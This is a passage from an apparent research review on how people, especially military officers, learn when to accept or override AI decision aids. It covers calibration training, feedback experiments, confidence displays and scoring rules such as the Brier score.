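They learned to be more cautious in general, the same kind of bias shift that earlier training produced. The researchers checked this by using a formula to remove each person's general overconfidence or underconfidence from their judgments, both before and after they had seen the AI's predictions. Any knowledge of which cells were hard to judge should have remained. The corrected judgments were barely more informative after people saw the predictions than before, and those who had seen probabilities gained no more than those who had seen only classifications.

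In both experiments, people moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, which helped only when that confidence was closer than their own to what their accuracy justified. An accurate AI that reports its certainty correctly can therefore make a less accurate user overconfident.

Training officers with a deliberately cautious display would be risky, though, because they could learn to undervalue the aid as well as to doubt themselves. The novices answered before seeing each prediction and could not change their answers, so the experiment did not test whether they would accept good advice. The test also took place in the same session as the training. Earlier work cited in the preprint found that people sometimes make better decisions with an AI that overstates its certainty, because they follow it more. The preprint recommends keeping the accurate probability available and disclosing any figure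 altered for teaching.

### Should ordinary calibration training be enough?

We should not expect ordinary calibration training to improve reliance by itself, because people deciding whether to rely on an aid must also estimate its accuracy, and the training does not correct that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, knowing their own accuracy better can make their reliance worse.

The officer in the earlier example, who is right 70 percent of the time but feels 90 percent sure, would override an aid she believes is right 80 percent of the time. If training lowered her confidence to 70 percent, she would start to follow the aid.

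| Right answers in 100 | Before training, keeping her own answers | After training, following the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is right 80% of the time, as she believes | 70 | 80 |
| The aid is right only 60% of the time in new conditions | 70 | 60 |

In the second row, her overconfidence had offset her mistaken belief about the aid. The training worked as intended, but because of it she got ten fewer answers right. To avoid this, she would also have to learn how accurate the aid is, both overall and on different kinds of cases.

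The case for calibration training is strongest when the aid is known to be more accurate than its users and the users are known to be overconfident. The students who ignored the equation met both conditions. Even then, the gain is more likely to be modest than large. If the relationship Caplin and colleagues found is causal, improving calibration by one standard deviation would add 1.4 percentage points to the 6.9 people gained from the AI without training. A gain of that size might justify half an hour of feedback for a task officers perform thousands of times. However, the same training could lead underconfident officers to override the aid more often.

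Training for this purpose should use the task that officers will do with the aid, because a correction learned on general-knowledge questions may not suit that task. Officers should also keep answering some questions before they see the aid's output, as people did in the income experiments. Instructors could then check whether officers' confidence in their own answers was drifting towards the aid's confidence.

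None of these experiments trained people in calibration and then tested them with two aids, one more accurate than they were and one less accurate. Such a test would be easy to run if the trainees knew each aid's record. People who had learned how accurate they were should follow the better aid more often and still reject most of the weaker aid's advice when they disagreed with it. If the training had only lowered their confidence, they would follow both aids more often.

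## Do people learn from feedback when to accept or override an AI aid?

People quickly learn from feedback whether an AI aid is good or bad overall. There is much less evidence that they learn which of a good aid's outputs to doubt, partly because few researchers have tested this with an aid whose errors follow a learnable pattern.

The aid in the earlier example is right 80 percent of the time overall but usually wrong in fog. After enough scored decisions, an officer might learn the 80 percent figure, which is overall learning. She might also learn to override the aid in fog, which is case-by-case learning. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the ideal result of case-by-case learning as a mental model from which the user can tell, for every input, whether to trust the AI. A user with even part of this knowledge will accept right outputs more often than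 wrong ones.

### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested overall learning in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9. Participants got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered each again.

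The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people chose the language model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
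|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (final question: one they were unsure of) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (final question: one they were unsure of) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (final question: one they were sure of and had right) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (final question: one they were sure of and had right) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (final question: one they were sure of) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers randomly chose who saw the correct answers. People who saw them followed the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. People who did not see them followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

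Four results were therefore enough for people to learn how reliable the assistant was overall. But this learning also made some people more likely to accept bad advice, even when they had strong reason to reject it. In the third experiment, the final advice was always wrong, and participants had started out 95 percent sure of the right answer. Among those who had received good advice earlier, participants who were told that it was correct gave up their own right answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent of those who were not told.

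The experiments could not have shown case-by-case learning from the assistants' records. No assistant was right about physics and wrong about probability, for example, so nobody could have learned to trust it on one subject and not the other. The records were also very short. Four results are easily enough to tell an aid that is always right from one that is always wrong, but the aids an officer has to choose between will be more alike. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 66 percent chance of getting four answers in a row right, and one that is right 70 percent of the time still has a 24 percent chance.

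Participants sometimes told good advice from bad, but they seem to have done it with knowledge they already had. In the first experiment, they followed the assistant's final advice 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues combined first and final conversations from all four experiments and found that people's ability to tell right advice from wrong depended on how sure they had been of their own answer. People who had been 50 percent sure were about equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, while those who had been 90 percent sure accepted right advice about 17 percentage points more often than wrong advice.

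People who never saw the correct answers also resisted some false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they adopted the assistant's view in 81 percent of disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Yet in the final conversation they trusted the unhelpful assistant as much as others trusted the helpful one. They had doubted particular answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable, whereas people who received feedback seem to have drawn that conclusion from it.

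Even then, some people did not act on it. Students in the first experiment who learned that an assistant had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still followed it 61 percent of the time on a question they were unsure about. They received no payment for right answers, so they may not have tried hard.

Reliance also started high. In the fourth experiment, people sided with the language model in 83 percent of disagreements during the first conversation, before it had a track record, so feedback on a good assistant had little room to raise reliance. Other people start out warier. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments in which outcome feedback increased the weight people gave an AI's predictions, more reliably than explanations of how the AI worked.

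According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), two earlier research teams found that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. An officer who sees an aid miscount the vehicles in a clear photograph may then distrust it on harder work that it does well.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

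Many aids display a confidence figure with each output. If the figure is higher for right outputs than for wrong ones, users can learn to tell them apart without knowing the subject. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this when the figures are misleading if taken at face value.

Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched colored dots move on a screen for one second, and then an AI named the color with the most dots and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, learned at once whether they were right, and earned one cent if they were. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence carried any information.

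The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| The AI's confidence | Judgments right in first 10 trials | Judgments right in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Usually above 50% when right and below 50% when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Too high throughout | 55% | 87% |
| Too low throughout | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

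Participants became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones case by case, rather than just more or less willing to accept the AI's answers overall. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end, when they also accepted 92 percent of its right answers. No group went without feedback for comparison, but participants had no other way to learn how reliable the AI's confidence figures were.

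Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of what a person believes after each trial. Suppose the AI states confidence *c*, and the person thinks it has probability *v* of being right. The model assumes that

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

The logarithms are of odds, so 90 percent confidence enters as the logarithm of 9 to 1. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the person's estimate at every level of confidence, and *w* is the person's sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone who takes the AI's figures at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. Someone with a *w* of 0 ignores the figures, and someone with a negative *w* believes the AI is more likely to be wrong when it is more confident.

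After the trial, the person learns whether the AI was right, which the model codes as *g* = 1, or wrong, coded as *g* = 0. The person's prediction error is *g* − *v*, and both beliefs then move by a fraction of it:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *β* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

The fractions *α* and *β* are learning rates. Each person has separate rates for trials where the AI was right and where it was wrong. A surprising result changes beliefs more than an expected one. A result at 50 percent confidence leaves *w* unchanged, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.

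Li and Steyvers estimate that the average participant began with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69. Such a person thinks the AI is right 65 percent of the time when it states 50 percent confidence, and 89 percent of the time when it states 90. If the AI then states 90 percent and is wrong, *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59, using the average learning rates in the group that had the overconfident AI (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*). The person's two estimates drop to 55 and 82 percent. After 50 trials, *b* in this group had fallen to −1.9 and *w* had risen to nearly 3. People with those values think the AI is right about 13 percent of the time when it states 50 percent confidence, but are almost certain it is right when it states 90.

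The group with reversed confidence had to abandon the natural assumption that higher confidence means greater accuracy, and many could not. In the last 20 trials, 44 percent of this group got no more than 60 percent of their judgments right, compared with fewer than 15 percent of people in the other groups. These unsuccessful learners ended with an average *w* near zero, so on average they treated the confidence figures as meaningless. The successful learners reached −2.15 and used the figures in reverse. Both began with the same assumption, but the successful learners adjusted *w* about 30 times as fast after the AI made an error.

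An aid can have reversed confidence on one kind of case, even though few designers would build one that way. For example, a classifier might be most confident when it mistakes decoys for tanks, because the decoys look more like tanks than real tanks do. Some officers would probably still trust its most confident identifications after seeing dozens of them scored as wrong.

Learning when to rely on a real aid would be harder than in these 50 trials, because the confidence figures here separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97 percent of the time. Li and Steyvers also gave participants no chance to form their own answers, so the experiment did not test whether an officer with a strong opinion would learn equally well. Participants learned how to read one number, which would not have helped them with an aid that displays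 no confidence, or the same confidence for everything.

### When users can check the answer themselves

People can also find an aid's errors by looking at the evidence. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bears, bicycles and ovens. For three-quarters of the photographs, participants could see an AI's suggestions, shaded darker where it was more confident. The AI was less accurate than people usually are at this task for some participants, about as accurate for others, and more accurate for the rest. Participants saw the right category after every photograph.

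All three AIs made people more accurate, including the one that was less accurate than they were. Ignoring that AI would have left their accuracy unchanged, and following it at random would have lowered it, so they must have accepted its right suggestions more often than its wrong ones. Their accuracy came close to the share of photographs that either the person alone or the AI classified correctly.

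Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations. Most people are experts at recognizing everyday objects and know when they are unsure. Participants had to rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high, which may have made them think harder. They may also have learned from the feedback how accurate the AI was and what its confidence meant.

The experiment could not separate these explanations. All participants stated their confidence and received feedback, and the published results average over the whole session, so they do not show whether people got better at using the AI with practice. The first explanation may be enough on its own. When an AI suggests "bear", a person can look again and see whether the blurred shape is a bear. That takes case-by-case judgment but no knowledge of the AI. If this explains their success, the result would apply to an officer checking a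 vehicle in a photograph but not to one reading a summary of documents she has no time to open.

### Warnings and debugging

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried to improve reliance by changing the advice instead of training the user. Their 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after reading a language model's advice, which was equally likely to be good or bad. One group received plain advice, another also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the reasoning questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

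| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, though the drop with the reminder was only borderline significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and Bo and colleagues did not adjust this result for multiple comparisons. On the jars, no change in the advice improved the balance. Leaving out the model's final answer there produced a bias shift, with the share of people who moved at all towards good advice falling from 91 to 67 percent and the share who moved towards bad advice falling from 85 to 57 percent.

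This does not contradict the results with the photographs. Participants saw four pieces of advice, with no training, on tasks they found hard to check. The experiment tested how people react to a cautionary message, not whether they can learn from experience. It does suggest that experience without feedback could mislead them, because on the reasoning questions their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

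In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) trained users by having them debug an AI's explanations. The task was to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. An AI gave its verdict and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. The 234 participants first judged ten reviews with the AI's help. Most of them then trained on eight more, saying whether the AI's verdict was right and correcting the highlighting where they thought it misleading. After each of these reviews, they saw whether the verdict had been right and which corrections they had missed. Then everyone judged another ten reviews.

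| People who did the debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Accuracy fell significantly, but the changes in reliance were too small to rule out chance. If people had learned which verdicts to doubt, the values in the last two rows would both have risen. People also didn't learn how accurate the AI was overall. Across the whole study, they believed it was right about six times in ten, when it was right eight times in ten. The training could not have corrected this, because the AI was right in only half of the training cases.

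He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early left a bad impression. The drop was larger among people who saw its errors first, although the differences between orders were not significant. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the session took 51 minutes on average. The exercise taught people that verdicts and explanations can be wrong but gave them no rule for recognizing which ones. They also couldn't easily check for themselves, because a well-written fake review looks genuine.

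### Telling people where an aid fails

An instructor could tell users about weaknesses in an aid that they do not discover themselves, and many may need this help. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to judge whether blood vessels in videos were stalled or flowing. Afterwards, 72 percent disagreed that they knew what types of errors the assistant made, or were unsure. Most thought it made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of vessel, even when the researchers had tuned it to favor one kind.

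Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote software that searches past cases for groups of similar ones in which people wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it. A language model then describes each group in plain words, and users study the descriptions before they start work. This training raised accuracy by 5.2 percent when people used an AI to help them look for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. Everyone in the experiment could see how accurate people and the AI were overall, so the trained group's advantage probably came from knowing more about particular kinds of picture. The same method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help.

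In an earlier experiment, Mozannar and colleagues asked people to describe for themselves where an AI was weak. Only half did so accurately, and those people performed significantly better than the rest.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the method had failed with the language model. They propose two measures of whether a weakness is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a given group of cases. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in that group divided by the number of right ones. Suppose the aid that is weak in fog handles 100 cases, 20 of them foggy. It gets 12 of the foggy cases wrong and 8 right, and makes another 8 errors in clear weather. Fog then has a coverage of 12 ÷ 20, or 60 percent, and an error ratio of 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5, so it would be well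 worth teaching.

The weaknesses of real aids may be harder to teach. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least once in three attempts. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 38 percent of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11 percent. An officer who had learned to distrust GPT-4o on that skill would still have no warning of the other 89 percent of its errors. If the pattern holds for newer models, instructors will have less to teach about an aid as it improves, and what they teach may go out of date with the next version.

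Stringham and colleagues also found that the earlier test had measured the wrong thing. People who learned a model's weaknesses became better at predicting when it would fail, but their final answers were no more accurate. Someone can correctly decide not to trust a model's algebra and still be unable to do it themselves. Knowing when a model is likely to fail might still help an officer who can pass the question to a specialist or ask for more information.

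These lessons gave people instruction rather than feedback on their own decisions. They resemble the art history lecture that improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's experiment, where a calibration graph did not. Scored practice might still help people apply what an instructor has told them about an aid's weaknesses, but neither experiment isolated the effect of such practice.

### The missing trial over repeated sessions

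Searches of the main preprint archive for computer science found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that scored people's reliance decisions over repeated sessions, though one may exist in medical or military research. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people use an AI's recommendations without knowing how the AI produces them. Participants received no feedback, and the paper leaves the effect of feedback about the AI's accuracy to future work.

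Li and Steyvers came closest, since they scored and paid for every judgment of whether the AI was right, but their participants finished in about nine minutes and did not return. In research on calibration training, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested participants after several months. There is no comparable evidence on whether an officer who has learned to read an AI aid's confidence would still read it correctly a month later, on different cases, or when each result takes a week to arrive.

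## How should a decision to accept or override be scored?

Running that missing trial would first require deciding what counts as a good reliance decision, and researchers disagree about this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported a rate of over-reliance, and 10 reported a measure that starts from the user's own first answer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, while others combine them into a sum or a ratio. The choice of score matters in training because trainees learn to do whatever earns points, and under some scores the easiest way to do that is to accept all of the AI's advice.

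### Why percentage correct misleads

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows a flaw in the obvious score, the percentage of final answers that are right. In its experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had established the right answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, also assessed each price, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75 percent of the time.

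| Share of all trials | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Overridden | 20.8% | 9.7% |
| Total | 75% | 25% |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode wrong advice gave the right one. Participants were therefore right in 54.2 + 9.7 = 63.9 percent of trials. They would have reached 75 percent by accepting every verdict without looking at the cars. An instructor who scored officers by their percentage of right answers would be teaching them to accept every verdict.

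Percentage correct can also rise when people have learned nothing useful. The experiment compared four displays. The simplest showed only the model's overall verdict, while the fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. People who saw the fullest display got 66.9 percent right, compared with 61.8 percent for the simplest. But they had mostly become more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. If the aid had been right only a quarter of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got 46 percent right with the fullest display and 50 percent with the simplest.

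Agreement between the two separate verdicts is an even clearer example. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the overall verdict was right. Yet when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted right advice 80 percent of the time instead of 71, and overrode wrong advice only 25 percent of the time instead of 37.5. Their percentage correct rose by almost four points, so scoring them on it would have rewarded them for responding to a meaningless cue.

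### Separating discrimination from willingness to override

A trainer can avoid this by counting overrides of right and wrong advice separately. Participants overrode 9.7 ÷ 25 = 38.8 percent of the wrong advice and 20.8 ÷ 75 = 27.7 percent of the right advice. The gap of 11 percentage points shows that they could distinguish wrong advice from right, but only slightly.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, turns these two rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of willingness to override. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness. We can model the user as finding each output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, and suspicion in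 each follows a bell curve of the same width. The user overrides any output that looks suspicious enough.

Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The response threshold, *c*, is how suspicious an output must look before the user overrides it, measured from the midpoint between the curves. If *H* is the share of wrong advice overridden and *F* is the share of right advice overridden, then

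*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the car buyers, *z*(0.388) is −0.285 and *z*(0.277) is −0.591, so *d*′ is about 0.31 and *c* about 0.44. If one of these buyers compared a wrong verdict with a right one, the wrong one would look more suspicious about 59 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The positive threshold means that they leaned towards accepting. These figures combine people and displays with different thresholds, so they may slightly understate what a typical participant could do.

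The buyers leaned towards accepting, but nowhere near enough. When both kinds of error are equally bad, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best threshold as

*c*\* = log((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ *d*′

where *s* is the share of cases that contain the signal, here the 25 percent in which the advice was wrong. This gives log(3) ÷ 0.31, or about 3.6. A user with this threshold would override fewer than one verdict in a thousand. Even if training had raised sensitivity to 1, the best possible accuracy would have been only 78 percent, and it would have taken a sensitivity of 2 to reach 87. An officer can therefore become much better at spotting bad advice while her percentage correct hardly changes.

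People often discriminate poorly between right and wrong AI answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgments of faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.43. In these disagreements, the AI was right roughly 62 percent of the time and people's final answers were right only about 52 percent of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

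Measuring accuracy and bias separately also shows what a new display or lesson has changed. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had participants agree or disagree with automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on each mission. They note that making automation more transparent can help people use it accurately but can also bias them towards agreeing with it. A trainer who recorded only how often officers agreed with the aid could not tell these effects apart.

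### Scores that use the first answer

The car buyers saw the advice before they answered, so we can't tell when it changed their minds. Schemmer and colleagues record an answer before and after the advice and calculate two percentages from these answers.

Relative AI reliance = right advice the user switched to ÷ all right advice given when the user's first answer was wrong

Relative self-reliance = wrong advice the user resisted ÷ all wrong advice given when the user's first answer was right

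A perfect user would score 100 percent on both. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right half the time. Among people who received no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent. Resisting 71.9 percent of wrong advice means switching to the other 28.1 percent, almost the same rate at which they switched to right advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but it was high because they seldom changed their minds.

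A second group saw the same kind of advice with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. They switched to the AI's advice 38.9 percent of the time when it was right and 30.5 percent when it was wrong, a wider gap than in the first group. The two measures are therefore misleading unless they are read together.

Both measures ignore cases in which the user and the aid give the same first answer, as does *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). If an officer and an aid both mistake a decoy for a tank, the case doesn't count toward her score, although she should have questioned the output. An older approach that Raees and Papangelis describe would count it as over-reliance. Neither of the two measures gives extra weight to more harmful errors. A trainee could also cheat by entering a first answer she believes is wrong, then switching to the right one when the aid suggests it. The trainer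 can prevent this by scoring first answers too.

A single score for these decisions depends heavily on what it includes. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini propose an appropriate reliance score for training doctors. It counts cases in which the doctor handled a disagreement with the AI correctly, or reached the right diagnosis after both had started with a wrong one. When both were right, the case counts only if the doctor became more confident, and when both were wrong and the doctor kept the diagnosis, it counts only if the doctor became less confident. The score is this count divided by the total number of cases.

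More than 300 medical professionals had a pooled score of 28 percent on this measure, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest treating anything below 30 as poor. They also found that doctors ignored right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 32 cases out of 100. If the doctor resolves every disagreement correctly but her confidence never changes, she will score only 32 percent. The 64 cases in which both were right add nothing to her score, even if her confidence stayed the same only because she was already certain.

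### Comparing users with the best possible choice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares users with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information. It distinguishes between the loss from accepting too much or too little advice and the loss from accepting the wrong pieces of advice.

In the example of the aid that is weak in fog, the officer could expect to get 70 of 100 cases right by working alone, 80 by always accepting the aid's output, and 86 by relying on herself in fog and on the aid otherwise. Guo and colleagues would call 80 the rational baseline, because it is the best she can do by always following the same party, and 86 the rational benchmark. If the cases are yes-or-no questions and her errors are independent of the aid's, they will disagree in about 38 cases, and she must accept the aid's output in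 about 72 percent of those to reach the benchmark.

| What the officer does when she disagrees | Right answers in 100 | Lost by accepting too many or too few | Lost by accepting the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts in clear weather only | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 72% at random | 77 | 0 | 9 |
| Accepts 50% at random | 75 | 5 | 6 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 6 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues split the losses by calculating how well a perfect judge would do if forced to accept the same share of outputs as the user. An officer who accepts half could have got 81 right by choosing the best half to accept. So five of her 11 lost answers are reliance loss, which comes from accepting too few outputs, and the other six are discrimination loss. They then divide both losses by the six-answer gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so that researchers can compare losses across tasks.

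This can change the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept too many of the AI's answers, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a general warning about over-reliance would not have addressed the main problem. In another experiment, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even perfect use of their own answers would hardly have improved on always accepting the AI's. A trainer could check for this in advance, because an exercise offers little reward for judging which answers to accept when the benchmark barely exceeds the baseline.

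The last row of the table shows a weakness in the method. An officer who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, since there is only one way to accept everything, even though she hasn't shown any discrimination. The method also assumes that the user must choose between her own answer and the aid's, so it does not cover an estimate she could average with her own or a plan she could edit.

The benchmark is also hard to calculate. If every case is unique, software that looks for the best response to each one can memorize the right answers, which makes the benchmark too high. Grouping similar cases avoids this but may make the benchmark too low. The method is therefore better suited to evaluating a course than to scoring an officer at the end of an afternoon.

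### When the officer should override

All these measures except Guo and colleagues' treat the two errors as equally costly, and theirs needs someone to specify the payoffs. In a task with two possible answers, the costs determine a simple rule. Let *C*ₐ be the cost of accepting wrong advice, *C*ₒ the cost of overriding right advice, and *p* the probability that the aid is wrong. Accepting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*ₐ, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*ₒ. Overriding is the better choice when

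*p* × *C*ₐ > (1 − *p*) × *C*ₒ

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*ₒ ÷ (*C*ₒ + *C*ₐ)

If the two errors are equally bad, the officer should override only when the aid is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that the aid labels vehicles as military or civilian, and that accepting a false "military" label is nine times as bad as overriding a true one. She should override that label whenever she thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The threshold is different for a "civilian" label because the errors have different consequences. If there are more than two possible answers, the aid's answer and her own may both be wrong, and she has to compare the two as before.

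The car buyers' decisions may score better or worse if the two kinds of error are not equally bad. In every 100 trials, they overrode 9.7 wrong verdicts and 20.8 right ones. This would have been better than accepting every verdict if accepting a wrong verdict was more than about 2.1 times as bad as overriding a right one. If it was more than about 3.5 times as bad, they should have overridden every verdict.

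A trainer therefore has to tell officers before the exercise how heavily each kind of error will be penalized, for example in points lost. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) used a point system in a simulated baggage-screening task to encourage participants to be more cautious, less cautious or neutral about reporting a threat.

### Why the officer should state a probability first

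Once the penalty for each kind of error is fixed, the trainer could add up each officer's penalties, but an officer's choice reveals very little about what she believed. If the penalties are equal, an officer who thinks the aid has a 51 percent chance of being wrong will override it, and so will one who thinks the chance is 99 percent. Their scores will match whether the aid turns out to be right or wrong, so the second officer can't learn from her score that she is overconfident.

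*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a score based on one threshold is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because many different beliefs lead to the same action and so earn the same score. Percentage correct is the special case in which the threshold is 50 percent.

To fix this, the trainer can ask the officer, before she accepts or overrides the aid, to state the probability that it is wrong. The trainer can then grade that probability with the Brier score, which is strictly proper, coding the outcome as 1 if the aid was wrong and 0 if it was right. Asking first also makes it harder for her to pick a number that justifies her decision.

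The trainer should still record the choice, because people do not always act on their stated probabilities. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues re-examined, people gave the chance that a defendant would be rearrested and a yes-or-no prediction. Their predictions did not consistently match their probabilities, and they performed better when giving probabilities. If the threshold is 10 percent, an officer who puts the chance of error at 60 percent but accepts the output needs help with the decision rule rather than with her estimate.

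In the same experiment, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore help officers accept a more suitable share of the AI's advice without helping them choose which advice to accept.

### How the Brier score averages over costs

The Brier score can be derived from the costs of military decisions. Suppose nobody knows yet how costly each error will be. If we scale the costs to add up to 1, with *t* for overriding right advice and 1 − *t* for accepting wrong advice, the threshold for overriding is *t*. Suppose the officer states a probability *f* that the aid is wrong, and the trainer uses it to decide for her, overriding if *f* is greater than *t* and accepting otherwise.

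If the aid was wrong, the officer loses 1 − *t* at every threshold from *f* to 1, where she would have accepted. Averaged over all thresholds, her loss is

∫ from *f* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *f*)² ÷ 2

If the aid was right, she loses *t* at every threshold from 0 to *f*, where she would have overridden. Her average loss is

∫ from 0 to *f* of *t* d*t* = *f*² ÷ 2

Both results are half the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is half the Brier score. If an officer gives a 30 percent probability that the aid is wrong, and it is wrong, she loses 0.7² ÷ 2 = 0.245, and her Brier score is 0.49. If she had said 90 percent, she would have lost 0.005.

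*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the same result for medical risk predictions. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) gets the whole Brier score instead of half, as does *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), whose loss formula contains a factor of 2. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea of building scores out of single decisions to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

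A trainer can also give some thresholds more weight than others. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that any such weighting gives a proper score, and that nearly every proper score for yes-or-no events takes this form. The logarithmic score, for example, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes as emphasizing rare decisions with serious consequences. The logarithmic score suits cases where the difference between a 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of error matters, but a trainee who declares an error impossible and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

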